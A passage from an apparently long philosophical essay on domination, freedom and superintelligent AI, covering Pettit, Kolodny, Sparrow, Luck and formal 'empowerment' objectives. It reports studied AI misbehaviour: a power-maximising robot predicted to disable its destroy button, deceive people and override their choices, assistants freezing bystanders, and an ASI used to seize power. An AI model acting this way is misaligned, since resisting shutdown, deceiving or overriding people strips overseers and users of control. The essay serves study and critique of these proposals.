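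Simpson thinks Pettit can't reply that people who haven't organised themselves have no joint power yet. When bathers on a beach see a swimmer in trouble, they already have the power to save him by forming a human chain, even though nobody has linked arms. Citizens have the power to resist a government in the same sense. So if the kind masters have no power over the slave, citizens have none over the state, and the state dominates them. If citizens do have joint power without organising, they dominate one another. Simpson concludes that even a community of saints would be unfree on Pettit's definition, and that any achievable kind of freedom has to rely partly on other people's virtue.

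Lovett and Pettit reply with the case of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of the people living nearby are strong enough to overpower her together. But even two who want to can't yet do it, because neither knows what the other wants and they have no plan for where to meet. Each would also take a risk by sounding out a stranger. They gain the power to attack her only if they know they share the wish and have a plan they both know about. Until then, they don't dominate her, though they might come to.

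Some groups already meet these conditions. Lovett and Pettit describe an African-American man who enters a café in a southern state in the early twentieth century. All the white customers know that if one of them tells him to leave, the rest will back the demand, by force if necessary, so they dominate him even if nobody says a word. Citizens of a healthy democracy are in a similar position towards their government, because each knows that others will support a protest against serious abuse, but they have no such understanding about attacking a random neighbour.

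This reply deals well with the jogger but less well with the three masters. Lovett and Pettit admit that three people can come to an understanding very easily, so the slave may have good reason to fear and flatter them. They say this reason comes from the probability that the masters will form a team, not from a power they already have, so it doesn't show that the masters dominate him. This is consistent with their definition, but it means that people can have good reason to grovel before others who don't dominate them, and that the reason depends on probability, much as Kramer and Carter would say.

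The same problem affects the Accountable Assistant. The ten people can correct and dismiss it, but the cook is only one of the ten, and Simpson doubts that a small share in a collective decision gives a person control over it. If the other nine could tell the Assistant to seize her savings, she would be at their mercy instead of the system's, and they would have a very capable tool to use against her. So whether the Assistant is better for her than the Ruler depends on what "accountable" means.

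Pettit offers a way to limit this danger. He distinguishes groups that can make new plans, such as a town council, from groups that can only carry out plans they already have, such as a team of lifeguards with a drill for each kind of emergency. He thinks the people of a democracy are like the lifeguards, because they have established ways to vote out a government or take it to court but none for acting together against a particular citizen. Similarly, drivers who follow the rules of the road can jointly avoid collisions but cannot jointly attack cyclists. On this model, the ten people could overrule or dismiss the Assistant but would have no procedure for using it against the cook.

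Niko Kolodny, whose own theory replaces domination with a different complaint, objects that people who can restrain a state could also stop restraining it and let it act against someone. Pettit replies that having a plan for checking the state doesn't give people a plan for ceasing to check it. This is persuasive for a nation of millions, who would find it hard to agree to stop without an organisation. It is less persuasive for ten people, who could agree in a single conversation. An Assistant that passed messages between them would make this easier, since any two who wished the cook harm could quickly find each other. To protect her, the Assistant would need fixed limits on what the others can make it do to any one person, and those limits would have to hold even if all nine of the others opposed them.

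### Kolodny on inferiority

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny agrees that something is wrong between the kindly master and his slave but thinks republicans have misdescribed it. On his view, the slave can complain of being another person's inferior. Pettit sets out this position in order to answer it. Kolodny thinks a person can be someone's inferior by being in their power, by having less power than they do over third parties, or by getting less respect and consideration for no good reason. The last two would explain what is wrong with a caste system even if nobody could interfere with anyone else.

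As Pettit reads Kolodny, unequal power makes someone an inferior only if the stronger person uses the power or welcomes having it, or the weaker person submits to it. Fear counts as submission, and so does gratitude to the stronger person for holding back. Even then, the inequality may be harmless if it is brief, limited, easy to escape, or part of an otherwise equal relationship. For example, a referee can send a player off the field but has no authority over her after the match.

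Kolodny objects that republicans worry about what happens in an imaginary world, when they should care about how people treat each other in this one. Pettit answers that he is concerned with an actual fact. An employee whose boss can fire her at will is in someone's power today. An employee whose firm might be sold to such a boss is not, though she may have reason to worry. Kolodny's objection would apply to a theory that treated these two employees alike, but Pettit's theory distinguishes them.

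Pettit then argues that inferiority can't replace domination, because people can be dominated without noticing. A woman may learn years later that someone had the power to interfere in her life throughout her youth. Pettit thinks she will recognise that she was badly placed at the time. But she was not anyone's inferior in Kolodny's sense, since neither of them showed any sign of the power and she never felt it.

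His other example is Nora, the wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald has legal power over her. Suppose Torvald is full of goodwill and regrets having this power. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, Torvald then doesn't subordinate Nora, and the complaint on her behalf disappears even though the law hasn't changed. On this reading, Nora could also end her subordination by refusing to defer. Pettit finds this troubling because it implies that people who submit are partly to blame for their position. He thinks only changes in law and social norms can free Nora, and that they would do so regardless of how she and Torvald feel.

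Pettit's example may not persuade anyone who doesn't already share his view. Many people will think Nora still has a complaint against the law, but some will think that if Torvald is as good as Pettit supposes, the marriage is fine and the law matters only because other husbands are worse. Pettit's conclusion is modest enough that this disagreement doesn't refute it. He allows that the same examples can support both theories, since slavery is wrong in so many ways that we can't use it to determine which wrong is basic. He treats domination and subordination as separate complaints, each with its own appeal.

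### When the superior party is not human

So far, the test agents have represented any powerful ruler. If the Restrained Ruler is a superintelligence rather than a human king, Kolodny's complaint changes much more than the others.

| What people might complain of | A human Restrained Ruler | A superintelligent Restrained Ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Probable interference (Kramer, Carter) | No complaint if it will certainly never interfere | The same |
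| Domination (Pettit) | Complaint | Complaint |
| Inferiority (Kolodny, as Pettit reads him) | Complaint if the ruler welcomes its power or people submit to it | No complaint against the system, though perhaps against people who control it |

Kramer and Carter have no reason to treat a machine differently from a giant. They ask how likely either is to interfere with people, and the Ruler, by stipulation, never will.

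For Pettit, anything with a will can dominate people, including a company or a state. He counts a system as an agent if it can reliably pursue a goal across varying circumstances, guided by its picture of them. It must also know that it has the power to interfere. A superintelligence could easily satisfy both conditions, and Robert Sparrow has concluded that even a friendly one would be our master. By contrast, Hamilton reports that Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram think algorithms can't dominate because they have no wills. That seems right for a program that scores loan applications by a formula, and Sparks and Jayaram add that the bank's officials must then answer to citizens. Their claim is much less plausible for a system that forms plans and carries them out.

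People pass Pettit's test if they can, figuratively, look a superintelligence in the eye, with no reason for fear or deference that comes from its power to interfere. They don't need to match its abilities. The Assistant's people could therefore pass even though it is far cleverer than they are, but the Ruler's people could not. The Ruler's people might also have no remedy, since laws protect people only from those whom someone is able to restrain. Pettit notes that a complaint of injustice can be addressed to a bystander who is able to put things right, rather than to a wrongdoer. The ten people could therefore direct their complaint at whoever could have given them the Assistant but gave them the Ruler instead.

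Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can make someone their inferior. He thinks ranking a person below a collective body is a kind of category mistake, and he traces our dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of social animals. A superintelligence has no place in a human pecking order, so on this account nobody under the Ruler is its inferior, and it would even be a better ruler than a kind human dictator with the same power. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable, but he considers inferiority the more serious complaint.

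Some people might still be inferior to others. Kolodny says the state is "other people" once we strip away the robes and badges, and the same may be true of a superintelligence that takes instructions from its owners. If one of the ten could give the Ruler orders, the other nine would have a complaint against that person. They might have a similar complaint if the Ruler always took that person's advice more seriously than theirs.

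We could extend Kolodny's account to include machines. A superintelligence that talked to people, granted them favours and received their thanks would resemble a master more than a company does, and people who felt grateful to it for leaving them alone would be behaving much as Kolodny thinks inferiors do. But then the Ruler could escape the complaint if it took no satisfaction in its power and nobody feared it or felt grateful to it. It could prevent fear and gratitude by hiding its existence. Pettit would have to say that the ten people were still unfree, even though none of them knew there was anything to fear.

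## Judging powerful agents by the power they leave to others

Republicans look at the power an agent holds over people. Some AI researchers would instead judge the agent by the power people keep. On this proposal, a superintelligence is better the more goals people can attain under it, regardless of which goals they actually have or how well they fare. The cook has more power when she can either keep her job or open a restaurant than when she can only keep her job, even if the job would make her happier.

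Sen's capability approach starts from a similar thought, but the ranking counts people's options instead of their welfare. This avoids a problem for desire theorists. A Guardian that spends a year talking the cook out of wanting her restaurant leaves her with no unmet desire, but it gains nothing on this measure because it hasn't added to what she can do. The difference between pleasing people and leaving them able to act may already matter for ordinary chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, warns that developers who optimise for users' short-term satisfaction may be unintentionally undermining users' long-term power.

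### Empowerment as an objective for AI

In 2005 the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv gave "empowerment" a mathematical definition:

E = max I(A; S′)

*A* is the agent's action, *S′* is the state of the world afterwards, and *I* is the mutual information between them, or how many bits knowing the action tells us about the state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If the cook has eight actions and each reliably leads to a different outcome, her empowerment is 3 bits, but it is zero if they all lead to the same outcome.

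Klyubin and his colleagues were interested in why animals seek out situations with more options. Jacob Cannell's forum essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* applied the idea to AI safety. Cannell argued that a safe AI only has to empower us and doesn't need a detailed model of human values, because almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more health, wealth and knowledge. He thought the values that differ most from empowerment are also the most likely to change, so building today's version of them into a powerful system could be disastrous. A selfish AI and an altruistic one would then differ mainly in whose empowerment they maximise. He admitted that this is also a problem, because we couldn't tell the two apart by what they say and do.

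Cannell noticed a flaw in the 2005 definition. Some string of characters you could type right now would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The definition counts that money as practically yours, though you have no way of working out what to type.

He also described an early experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues, in which an assistant in a simple grid world tried to keep as many places as possible within another agent's reach. It opened doors for the other agent and, if it planned far enough ahead, got out of the way. With a shorter planning horizon, it blocked the other agent from entering a tunnel that had few places to go but led to the reward. This was roughly what the Guardian did to the cook, although the assistant had no information about the other agent's goal.

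*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models. It trains a coding assistant to fill in text that a model can predict with high confidence and to stop where the prediction becomes uncertain, so the assistant writes the boilerplate and leaves the design decisions to the programmer.

### How to measure one person's power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) gives the most detailed proposal. Its AI system, called the robot, has a model of how the world works and a list of goals that a person might have. It is not given people's actual goals and does not estimate them. A goal *g* is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which a cook's restaurant is open.

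For each goal, the robot predicts what the person would do if she had it. The prediction starts from how good each action would look to her:

Qₕ(s, g, aₕ) = E[ min E( U(s′, g) + γₕ Vₕ(s′, g) ) ]

*s* is the present state, *aₕ* is an action open to person *h*, and *s′* is the state that follows. *U* is 1 if *s′* attains the goal and 0 otherwise. *Vₕ* is the value *h* expects from then on, and γₕ, a number slightly below 1, discounts it for delay. The inner average E is over chance events, and the outer one is over what *h* expects other people to do, including following social norms. The minimum is over everything the robot hasn't publicly committed to avoid, so the cook plans as if the robot will do the worst of these things.

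People don't always choose the action that looks best, so the robot predicts a mixture:

πₕ = νₕ πₕ⁰ + (1 − νₕ) softmax(βₕ Qₕ)

The person acts out of habit, following πₕ⁰, with probability νₕ. Otherwise she chooses each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power βₕQₕ. When βₕ is zero she picks at random, and as it grows she picks the best action more reliably. This deals with Cannell's cryptocurrency example, because a person who can't find the right string hardly ever types it.

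The robot then works out Vₕᵉ(s, g), the chance that she would really attain the goal, given these predictions and its own plans. Her expectations can be wrong, so this may differ from the value she expected. Her power in bits is:

Wₕ(s) = log₂ Σ Vₕᵉ(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals on the list. If the cook can be sure of keeping her job or of opening the restaurant, whichever she wants, the sum is 2 and she has 1 bit of power. If the Guardian will always block the restaurant, she has 0 bits. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options. Suppose ζ = 2 and someone can only choose between two coin tosses, which gives her a half chance of reaching any one of four results. Her sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, so she has no more power than someone with a single certain outcome.

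A robot that maximised this figure would limit the number of options it gave a person. If it could offer any number, each leading to a different goal, it would offer about (*e*^βₕ − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 19 for ζ = 2 and βₕ = 3. With more options than that, she would lose more power through her mistakes than she gained from the extra options.

### Adding up across people and time

To compare situations that involve several people, Heitzig and Potham combine their powers as follows:

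Uᵣ(s) = −( Σ 2^(−ξWₕ(s)) )^η

The sum now runs over people. The figure is always negative, and higher is better. The parameter ξ sets how strongly the robot favours people with little power, and η, which is greater than 1, makes it avoid moments when everyone has little power at once. The robot cares about the future too, through the total

Vᵣ(s) = Uᵣ(s) + γᵣ E[Vᵣ(s′)]

where γᵣ is its own discount factor. It usually takes the action that leads to the highest total, but Heitzig and Potham have it sometimes take others. They expect any measure of power to miss something important, and hope that a robot which doesn't maximise too hard will do less damage when that happens.

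They set ξ = 1 to protect a person's last choice. If two people have two options each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. Taking away one person's choice raises her term to 1, and no gain to the other person can bring the sum back down to 1. But this protects her only against gains to one other person. Suppose the Allocator rules ten people with two options each, so the sum is 5. If it takes away one person's last choice and gives the other nine a third option, the sum falls to 1 + 9 × ⅓ = 4, which counts as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that, in general, gains to *k* other people can never make up for the loss if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against gains to nine others therefore requires a ξ of at least 3.3, and protecting her against gains to a million requires about 20.

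The 2026 paper derives slightly different formulas from a list of axioms. One axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population leaves the total unchanged, so the robot can't raise its score by creating a few people with enormous power. A parameter also penalizes uncertainty about how much power people will have.

### The simulation and the predictions

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid world with one robot and one simulated human. A locked door separated the human from a green square she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know about the green square and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside. This shows that a robot can be useful without knowing what someone wants, at least when the action that most empowers her is also the one she wants. With only one human,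 the experiment couldn't test how the robot divides power between people. The human also had no option that would reduce her later power, so the robot never had a reason to stop her. The 2026 paper reports no new simulations and includes a call for independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail.

Other results come from working through small examples on paper. If the robot can bind itself in advance to respond to people's orders in a certain way, it generally chooses to, because people can then plan around what it will do. It also splits resources evenly in most cases, and asks for confirmation when people might have given an order by mistake. In the 2025 version it asks twice before obeying someone with a 10 per cent error rate, but in the 2026 version, which also counts the loss from delaying a correct order, it asks once.

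One worrying prediction is that a robot with a pause button and a destroy button will usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, since destroying the robot would permanently deprive people of its help. In one example, a person has an effective 100 goals within reach with the robot's help and a 1 per cent chance at each step of pressing the destroy button. The robot disables the button no matter how well she could manage without its help. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, it leaves the button working only if she would still have at least 92 goals within reach without its help. People can dismiss the Accountable Assistant whenever they like, so a robot that maximised their power would usually not qualify as one.

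The robot may also deceive people. Suppose two people can each cooperate or defect, and each does better by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses. If they predict each other correctly, one is certain to get what she wants and the other has a one in three chance. If the robot makes each believe the other will defect, both cooperate, and each has a three in four chance. This raises their combined score, so the robot prefers to deceive them. Heitzig and Potham reply that such things happen only when they increase people's total power, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. A welfarist could likewise defend the Guardian's interference by pointing out that it happens only when it raises welfare.

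### Protecting people's power from their own choices

The same reasoning can lead the robot to override people. Heitzig and Potham consider a pill that puts the person who takes it into a permanent coma. The pill gives her one more option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. In their example, the robot hands it over only if the chance that she will take it at each step is less than about one in a million.

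The cook's restaurant works similarly. Suppose she can attain sixteen goals in any year without the option of opening it and seventeen with it, but opening it would put her in debt for ten years, when she could attain only four a year. Take ξ = 1 and ignore η and discounting. Leaving the option open for a year raises her score by 1/16 − 1/17, or 0.004. Opening the restaurant lowers her score by 10 × (1/4 − 1/16), or 1.9. The robot should therefore leave the option open only if the chance that she will take it that year is below about 0.2 per cent.

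The Guardian cancelled the cook's transfer to protect her welfare, and this robot would cancel it to protect her options. She has the same complaint against both, because she wanted to give up those options for something else. People often do this when they marry, have children or enter a monastery. It wouldn't help to turn the objective into a limit, so that the robot could pursue other aims but could never let people's power fall. The cook's own choice would reduce her power, so the robot would have to stop her to stay within the limit.

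A distinction seems to be missing between what the robot does to people's options and what people themselves do with them. Carlsmith's 2024 essay *Being nicer than Clippy* makes a distinction of this kind central to how powerful agents should treat others. Clippy is an imaginary AI, familiar from Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Carlsmith points out that a strict utilitarian with enough power would do much the same, because the atoms in human bodies could produce more pleasure if they were used differently. In his view, we are nicer than Clippy partly because we like better things than paperclips, but also because we give other agents' preferences some weight of their own. He doesn't think those preferences are all that matters, because sadists have preferences too.

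Much of this niceness is respect for boundaries. Carlsmith imagines a group of law-abiding people who spend their money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their back gardens. Most of us would find this wasteful but wouldn't think we had a right to stop them. He calls the wish to control what others do within their own sphere a "meddling preference". Theories of what makes the world better tend to produce such preferences because they evaluate the whole world, including other people's gardens. Ranking by total power does this as much as ranking by total welfare. The Guardian and the power-maximising robot both have a meddling preference about the cook's savings.

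Carlsmith thinks we may cross boundaries to prevent serious harm, usually when someone inside is violating another person's boundaries. Privacy doesn't protect parents who torture their children, and borders don't protect a state that is committing genocide. But he thinks that someone who woke up in a peaceful civilisation of paperclip makers, with no suffering and little happiness, should mostly leave it alone, even with the power to take over. On this view, the Guardian has no right to cancel the transfer, and the Allocator is the kind of aggressor people may use force against.

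The idea needs an account of what belongs in each agent's sphere, and Carlsmith admits that he doesn't have one. He asks whether wild animals own their territory and whether we may tax rich paperclip makers to help poor people who prefer staples. This gap matters less in the cook's case, since hardly anyone would say her savings belong in the Guardian's sphere. The idea also might not go far enough for republicans. Carlsmith imagines his paperclip makers lawfully becoming more powerful than everyone else combined, and stipulates that they will go on respecting other people's boundaries. He thinks it would be a catastrophic waste if they turned most of the universe into paperclips, but very different from an attack. Pettit would say that everyone else was already living at the paperclip makers' mercy, even while their boundaries were respected.

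### Whose power, and over what

An assistant that gives one person more power may leave someone else with less. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander's actions made less difference to what happened than they would have with an assistant that moved at random.

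| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal, and others left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did nothing for the user. The goal-inferring assistants also froze bystanders who came near the user, perhaps because the bystanders' movements interfered with the user's inferred goal. The empowerment assistants did less harm in every row, though the difference in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. They still disempowered the bystander in at least a quarter of the layouts.

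Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the others. The user achieved fewer goals as a result.

Heitzig and Potham's formula counts everyone from the start, but it can still favour concentrating power. If a person's power in bits grew with the square of her resources, and the robot had one unit of resources to divide between two people, it would give it all to one of them. Heitzig and Potham also haven't yet studied people's power over one another. If one of the cook's possible goals is to have her neighbour as a servant, the measure counts that goal among her options and reflects the harm only through the options her neighbour loses.

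Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one goal. If the list has a single entry for running a restaurant and twenty for different holiday destinations, a Guardian that forbade restaurants and opened up two new resorts would count as giving the cook more power, even if she doesn't care about resorts. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could give more weight to goals it learns people are likely to have. This would make the measure more sensible, but the robot would have to guess what people want, and it could again improve its score by changing their desires. They say a poor choice of goals or level of detail could lead to "wishful thinking" by the system.

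### How the four agents rank

Welfare figures don't measure how many goals people can attain, so we need new numbers to rank the agents. Suppose each person can reliably attain sixteen goals under the Ruler or the Assistant, and eight under the Guardian, which blocks the other eight. Under the Allocator, nine people can attain thirty-two each, and the person it uses can attain one. With ξ = 1, each person adds 1 divided by the number of goals they can attain to the total, and a lower total is better.

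| Agent | Goals within each person's reach | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable Assistant | 16 | 0.63 |
| Restrained Ruler | 16 | 0.63 |
| Guardian | 8 | 1.25 |
| Allocator | 32 for nine people, 1 for one | 1.28 |

This reverses the welfarists' order for the Guardian and the two agents with 8s. But a Guardian that cured enough illnesses to leave people with twenty goals each, even after blocking the goals it disapproved of, would score 0.5 and come first. The Allocator would rank above the original Guardian if its nine beneficiaries had sixty-four goals each, but it could never rank above the Assistant, because the person the Allocator uses adds 1 to the total.

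The Ruler and the Assistant tie because the measure depends on what an agent will do, and the Ruler will never stop anyone, even from getting rid of it. The tie breaks if people plan for the worst, as they do in the 2025 model. Suppose a robot will do either of two tasks depending on which of two buttons someone presses. If it has committed itself to what each button does, a fully rational person has 1 bit of power. If it has a plan but no commitment, she has no reason to prefer either button and presses one at random, which leaves her with −1 bit. The Assistant's people have such a commitment from it, but the Ruler's people have only a plan. However, Heitzig and Potham say they included this caution to encourage the robot to make commitments, not because it is realistic. In the 2026 version, people can learn from how the robot has behaved, so the Ruler would tie with the Assistant again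 after enough years of restraint.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest making people less dependent on the system by having it assume a small chance that it will turn into an agent that minimises their power. If that happened to the Ruler, each person might be left with one goal, for a total of 10, while the Assistant's people could dismiss it. If the chance is one in a hundred, the Ruler's expected total rises from 0.63 to 0.72. If it is one in a million, the total rises by about 0.00001, so the Assistant still ranks higher, but by a much smaller margin than Pettit thinks it should.

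## Does a reliably benevolent superintelligence still dominate?

Many researchers who fear superintelligence hope to make it friendly, so that it keeps caring about people's interests however powerful it becomes. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that their success would still be a disaster. He starts from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if computers ever got control, humans would survive at their sufferance, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow asks why anyone would consider it lucky to be kept as a pet.

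### Sparrow's argument

The argument applies Pettit's theory of freedom to a friendly superintelligence:

1. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in people's choices whenever it wanted to.
2. People could not check it or remove it.
3. If an agent can interfere in people's choices and they cannot check it, they are unfree, however well it treats them.
4. So people living with a friendly superintelligence would be unfree.

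Sparrow takes the second premise, that a superintelligence could outwit any human attempt to limit its power, from the people he is arguing against. He calls it an article of faith among writers on superintelligence, and points out that nobody would need to make such a system friendly if humans could limit its power. The belief is still common. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) compare people trying to control a superintelligence determined to thwart them to small children trying to control an adult.

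A defender of friendly AI could say that it would interfere only when this was in our interests. Sparrow replies that the same is true of a benevolent dictator, and that we are free under such power only if we could resist it.

Perhaps the system could first ask people what they want, then work like the executive branch of a government, finding the best way to carry out their decisions. Sparrow thinks this is partly right, since an AI can clearly be a tool for reaching our own goals. But he says power has to be "hostage to reason", meaning that a government must give its citizens reasons they accept, and they must be able to stop it if they aren't convinced, by overthrowing it as a last resort. A superintelligence might listen to the cook and release her savings, but only because it had decided to.

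Even a system that did obey someone might leave everyone else without this last resort. The forum essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* imagines that an American defence agency builds the first superintelligence and the head of the project uses it to seize power. If the president sends the army, the system defeats it. The essay argues that democracy depends on a balance of power, which even a well-aligned superintelligence would end by default.

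Some researchers want a guarantee that a friendly AI will never become unfriendly. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits. He thinks people would still be unfree under a system that never wanted to harm them, because it could harm them if it did want to. They would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to. He is unsure whether something with such limits on its desires would count as an agent, and he doubts that anyone could impose those limits on a superintelligence. Fixed motives would also be risky, since the machine might keep serving an idea of our interests that we no longer shared.

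Sparrow expects people living under a superintelligence to behave like pets. Dogs and cats work to please us so that we will feed them, and people might pander to a superintelligence to make it less likely to turn on them. They would also find it harder to make plans if they had to keep wondering how it would react. Both effects depend on people being unsure of the system, so they would fade if everyone knew it was reliable. Sparrow's main complaint would remain, because people would still be free only as long as the superintelligence allowed it, just as even a well-treated dog runs and plays only when its owner lets it.

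The comparison with pets suits the Guardian better than the Restrained Ruler. Owners decide what a dog eats, when it goes out and whether it has puppies, but the Ruler makes no such decisions for people. People under the Ruler are more like Pettit's bridled horse, whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) also uses our treatment of animals as a model, and proposes a "Shepherd Test" of how an AI handles its power over less capable agents. An AI that treated us considerately might pass this test, but Sparrow would still object to its having that power over us.

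Sparrow concludes that making AI friendly is a distraction. He argues that if AI research might produce a superintelligence, we have strong reason to halt the research that could lead there, and should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. He doesn't claim to know whether the risk is real. He also accepts that in some circumstances we should agree to become an AI's pets, though the benefits would have to be spectacular. Someone dying of a disease that only a superintelligence could cure might think a cure was benefit enough. Sparrow doesn't say how to weigh freedom against such benefits, and the case for halting research depends on how we weigh them as well as on the claim that we would be unfree.

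### Luck's reply

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) explains why it matters whether Sparrow is right. Most of us board planes despite the risk of a crash because we expect to arrive safely. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, we would stay at home whatever the odds of a crash. Similarly, if even a friendly superintelligence would be bad for us, we needn't work out how likely an unfriendly one is.

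In Luck's restatement of the argument, we should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us, and so we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. He then replaces the superintelligence with God, meaning only a being with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the friendly AI. This being need never have intervened in the world.

Sparrow's reasons for thinking that a benevolent superintelligence would dominate us also apply to God. God would interfere only for good reasons, but Sparrow has said that benevolence isn't enough to prevent domination. God might consult us, but we couldn't overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. Sparrow also questions whether a system with hardwired motives would be an agent, but that doesn't distinguish the superintelligence from God. A perfectly good being cannot want anything immoral, and theologians still regard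 God as an agent. Most of us are likewise agents even though we are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun.

So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should apparently hope that God does not exist. Luck thinks this will trouble people who want God to exist, whether or not they believe in God. A determined republican could accept this conclusion, since the Latin Bible calls God *Dominus*, or master.

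The two cases also differ in a way that Luck does not discuss. The superintelligence, unlike God, would have been built by engineers, who in building it would have decided for everyone else who was to have final authority. Someone could be glad that God exists and still think the engineers had no right to make that decision. This matters because Sparrow's conclusion is about whether to do the research.

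Luck thinks a person who wants God to exist should give up the first premise, that we should want to be free. He describes two futures in which humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to develop technologies that transform human life, and people gradually become decadent despite the system's efforts. To protect their luxuries, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. In the first future, the system cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the system can act against human interests, and it stops the attack.

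Luck says the second future is better, although the superintelligence dominates people in it. We should therefore want a system that never acts against our interests *for the wrong reasons*, rather than one that never acts against them at all. He calls this wanting to be optimally free instead of maximally free. The right kind of dominator would give people as much freedom as possible while keeping the ability to interfere when that was right. It would prevent only wrongs serious enough to justify the loss of freedom. For example, it would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding a child a little too harshly.

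Luck claims only that if a friendly superintelligence were the right kind of agent, our having less freedom would not be what made it bad. He isn't confident that it would be that kind of agent, and he does not claim that it would be good.

Even this seems to go beyond his examples. He himself says that we have to weigh the value of interfering against the loss of freedom, and that loss is still bad when the interference is justified. The two futures show that being dominated can be better than the alternative, which Sparrow already accepts. They disagree about how often that would be true, and neither gives a way to measure it.

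In a short published response, *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call Luck's approach highly problematic if we understand how the superintelligence works, and even more problematic if we don't. The second case is clearly a problem, because if we don't understand the system, we can't tell whether it interferes for the right reasons, and Luck's whole proposal depends on that. If we do understand it, Luck could reply that we might at least be able to check.

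### What a friendly agent cannot want

Sparrow describes hardwired friendliness in one place as never acting against our *wishes* and in another as being unable to act against our *interests*. The Guardian case shows the difference. If its designers made it incapable of wanting anything but what is best for the cook, it would cancel her transfer for that very reason. It would still have the power to override her, though not to harm her, like a slaveholder who is too tender-hearted to whip anyone but can still forbid people to marry, or sell them to what he considers a better home.

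Under Pettit's 1997 definition, power is arbitrary unless something forces it to track people's interests as they themselves judge them. So a superintelligence that was unable to want to harm anyone would still dominate people, unless it was also unable to want to overrule their decisions about their own lives.

| The superintelligence | Could it cancel the cook's transfer? | Does it dominate her, on Pettit's view? |
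|---|---|---|
| Cannot want to harm her | Yes, if it thinks she will be better off | Yes |
| Will never want to override her | Yes, though it never will | Yes |
| Cannot want to override her | No | No, but anyone able to redesign it might |

The Restrained Ruler is in the middle row. On this view, its people would be free if its designers had made it unable to want to stop them. But the people would then have reason to worry about the designers. If engineers can change what the system is able to want, they have power over the ten people. If nobody can change it, the ten are permanently bound by the designers' definition of overriding someone.

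The difference between the last two rows is also less clear than it looks. Sparrow says that a machine that never wants to harm us still dominates us because it could harm us if it wanted to. But this is equally true of a machine that *cannot* want to harm us, since its design limits its desires but not its strength. Sparrow might answer that what a machine could do if it wanted to doesn't matter when the desire can never arise. Kramer would agree, but he would say the same when the desire certainly *will* never arise, as with his gentle giant.

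Republicans therefore need to explain why it matters so much whether an agent is unable to want to interfere or simply never will. This is fairly easy to explain for human beings, because even a kindly slaveholder may change. It is harder for a machine whose motives never change and would restrain it in every situation it could meet. If saying that this machine "could" interfere means only that a different machine would have done so, it is hard to see why that makes anyone less free.

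### Protecting third parties

In the second of Luck's two futures, the superintelligence stops humanity for the sake of the aliens. Luck says this isn't better for humanity, judged by its own interests at the time, so the comparison between the two futures isn't about paternalism. Mill, Kant and Carlsmith all allow force to protect other people, so they could approve of stopping humanity's attack and still want the Guardian to leave the cook's savings alone.

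Luck says in a footnote that his point could be recast in terms of paternalism, but there he claims only that we should want whatever degree of paternalism is justified. Someone who thinks paternalism towards competent adults is never justified could agree.

The philosophers Price and Vold are also more comfortable with limits that protect others. They point out that losing the freedom to behave badly isn't always a loss, and count bans on slavery and child factory labour as progress. But they doubt that we are ready for machines as "ethical overlords", and ask whether we want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo" where we might not notice the fences. One freedom they give as an example is favouring our own group over strangers. Most of what people do affects somebody else a little, so a superintelligence that interfered only to protect third parties could still regulate much of life. Luck's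 rule that an interference must be worth the freedom it takes away would prevent some of this, though the superintelligence would apply the rule itself.

Stopping an atrocity doesn't always require domination either. Luck suggests that terrorist groups and rogue states should be dominated if nothing else will stop them. But on Pettit's view, a democratic state can arrest a terrorist without dominating him if he has an equal share in controlling its laws. Luck's second future is different because humanity as a whole has become corrupt, and people would switch the superintelligence off if they could and then attack.

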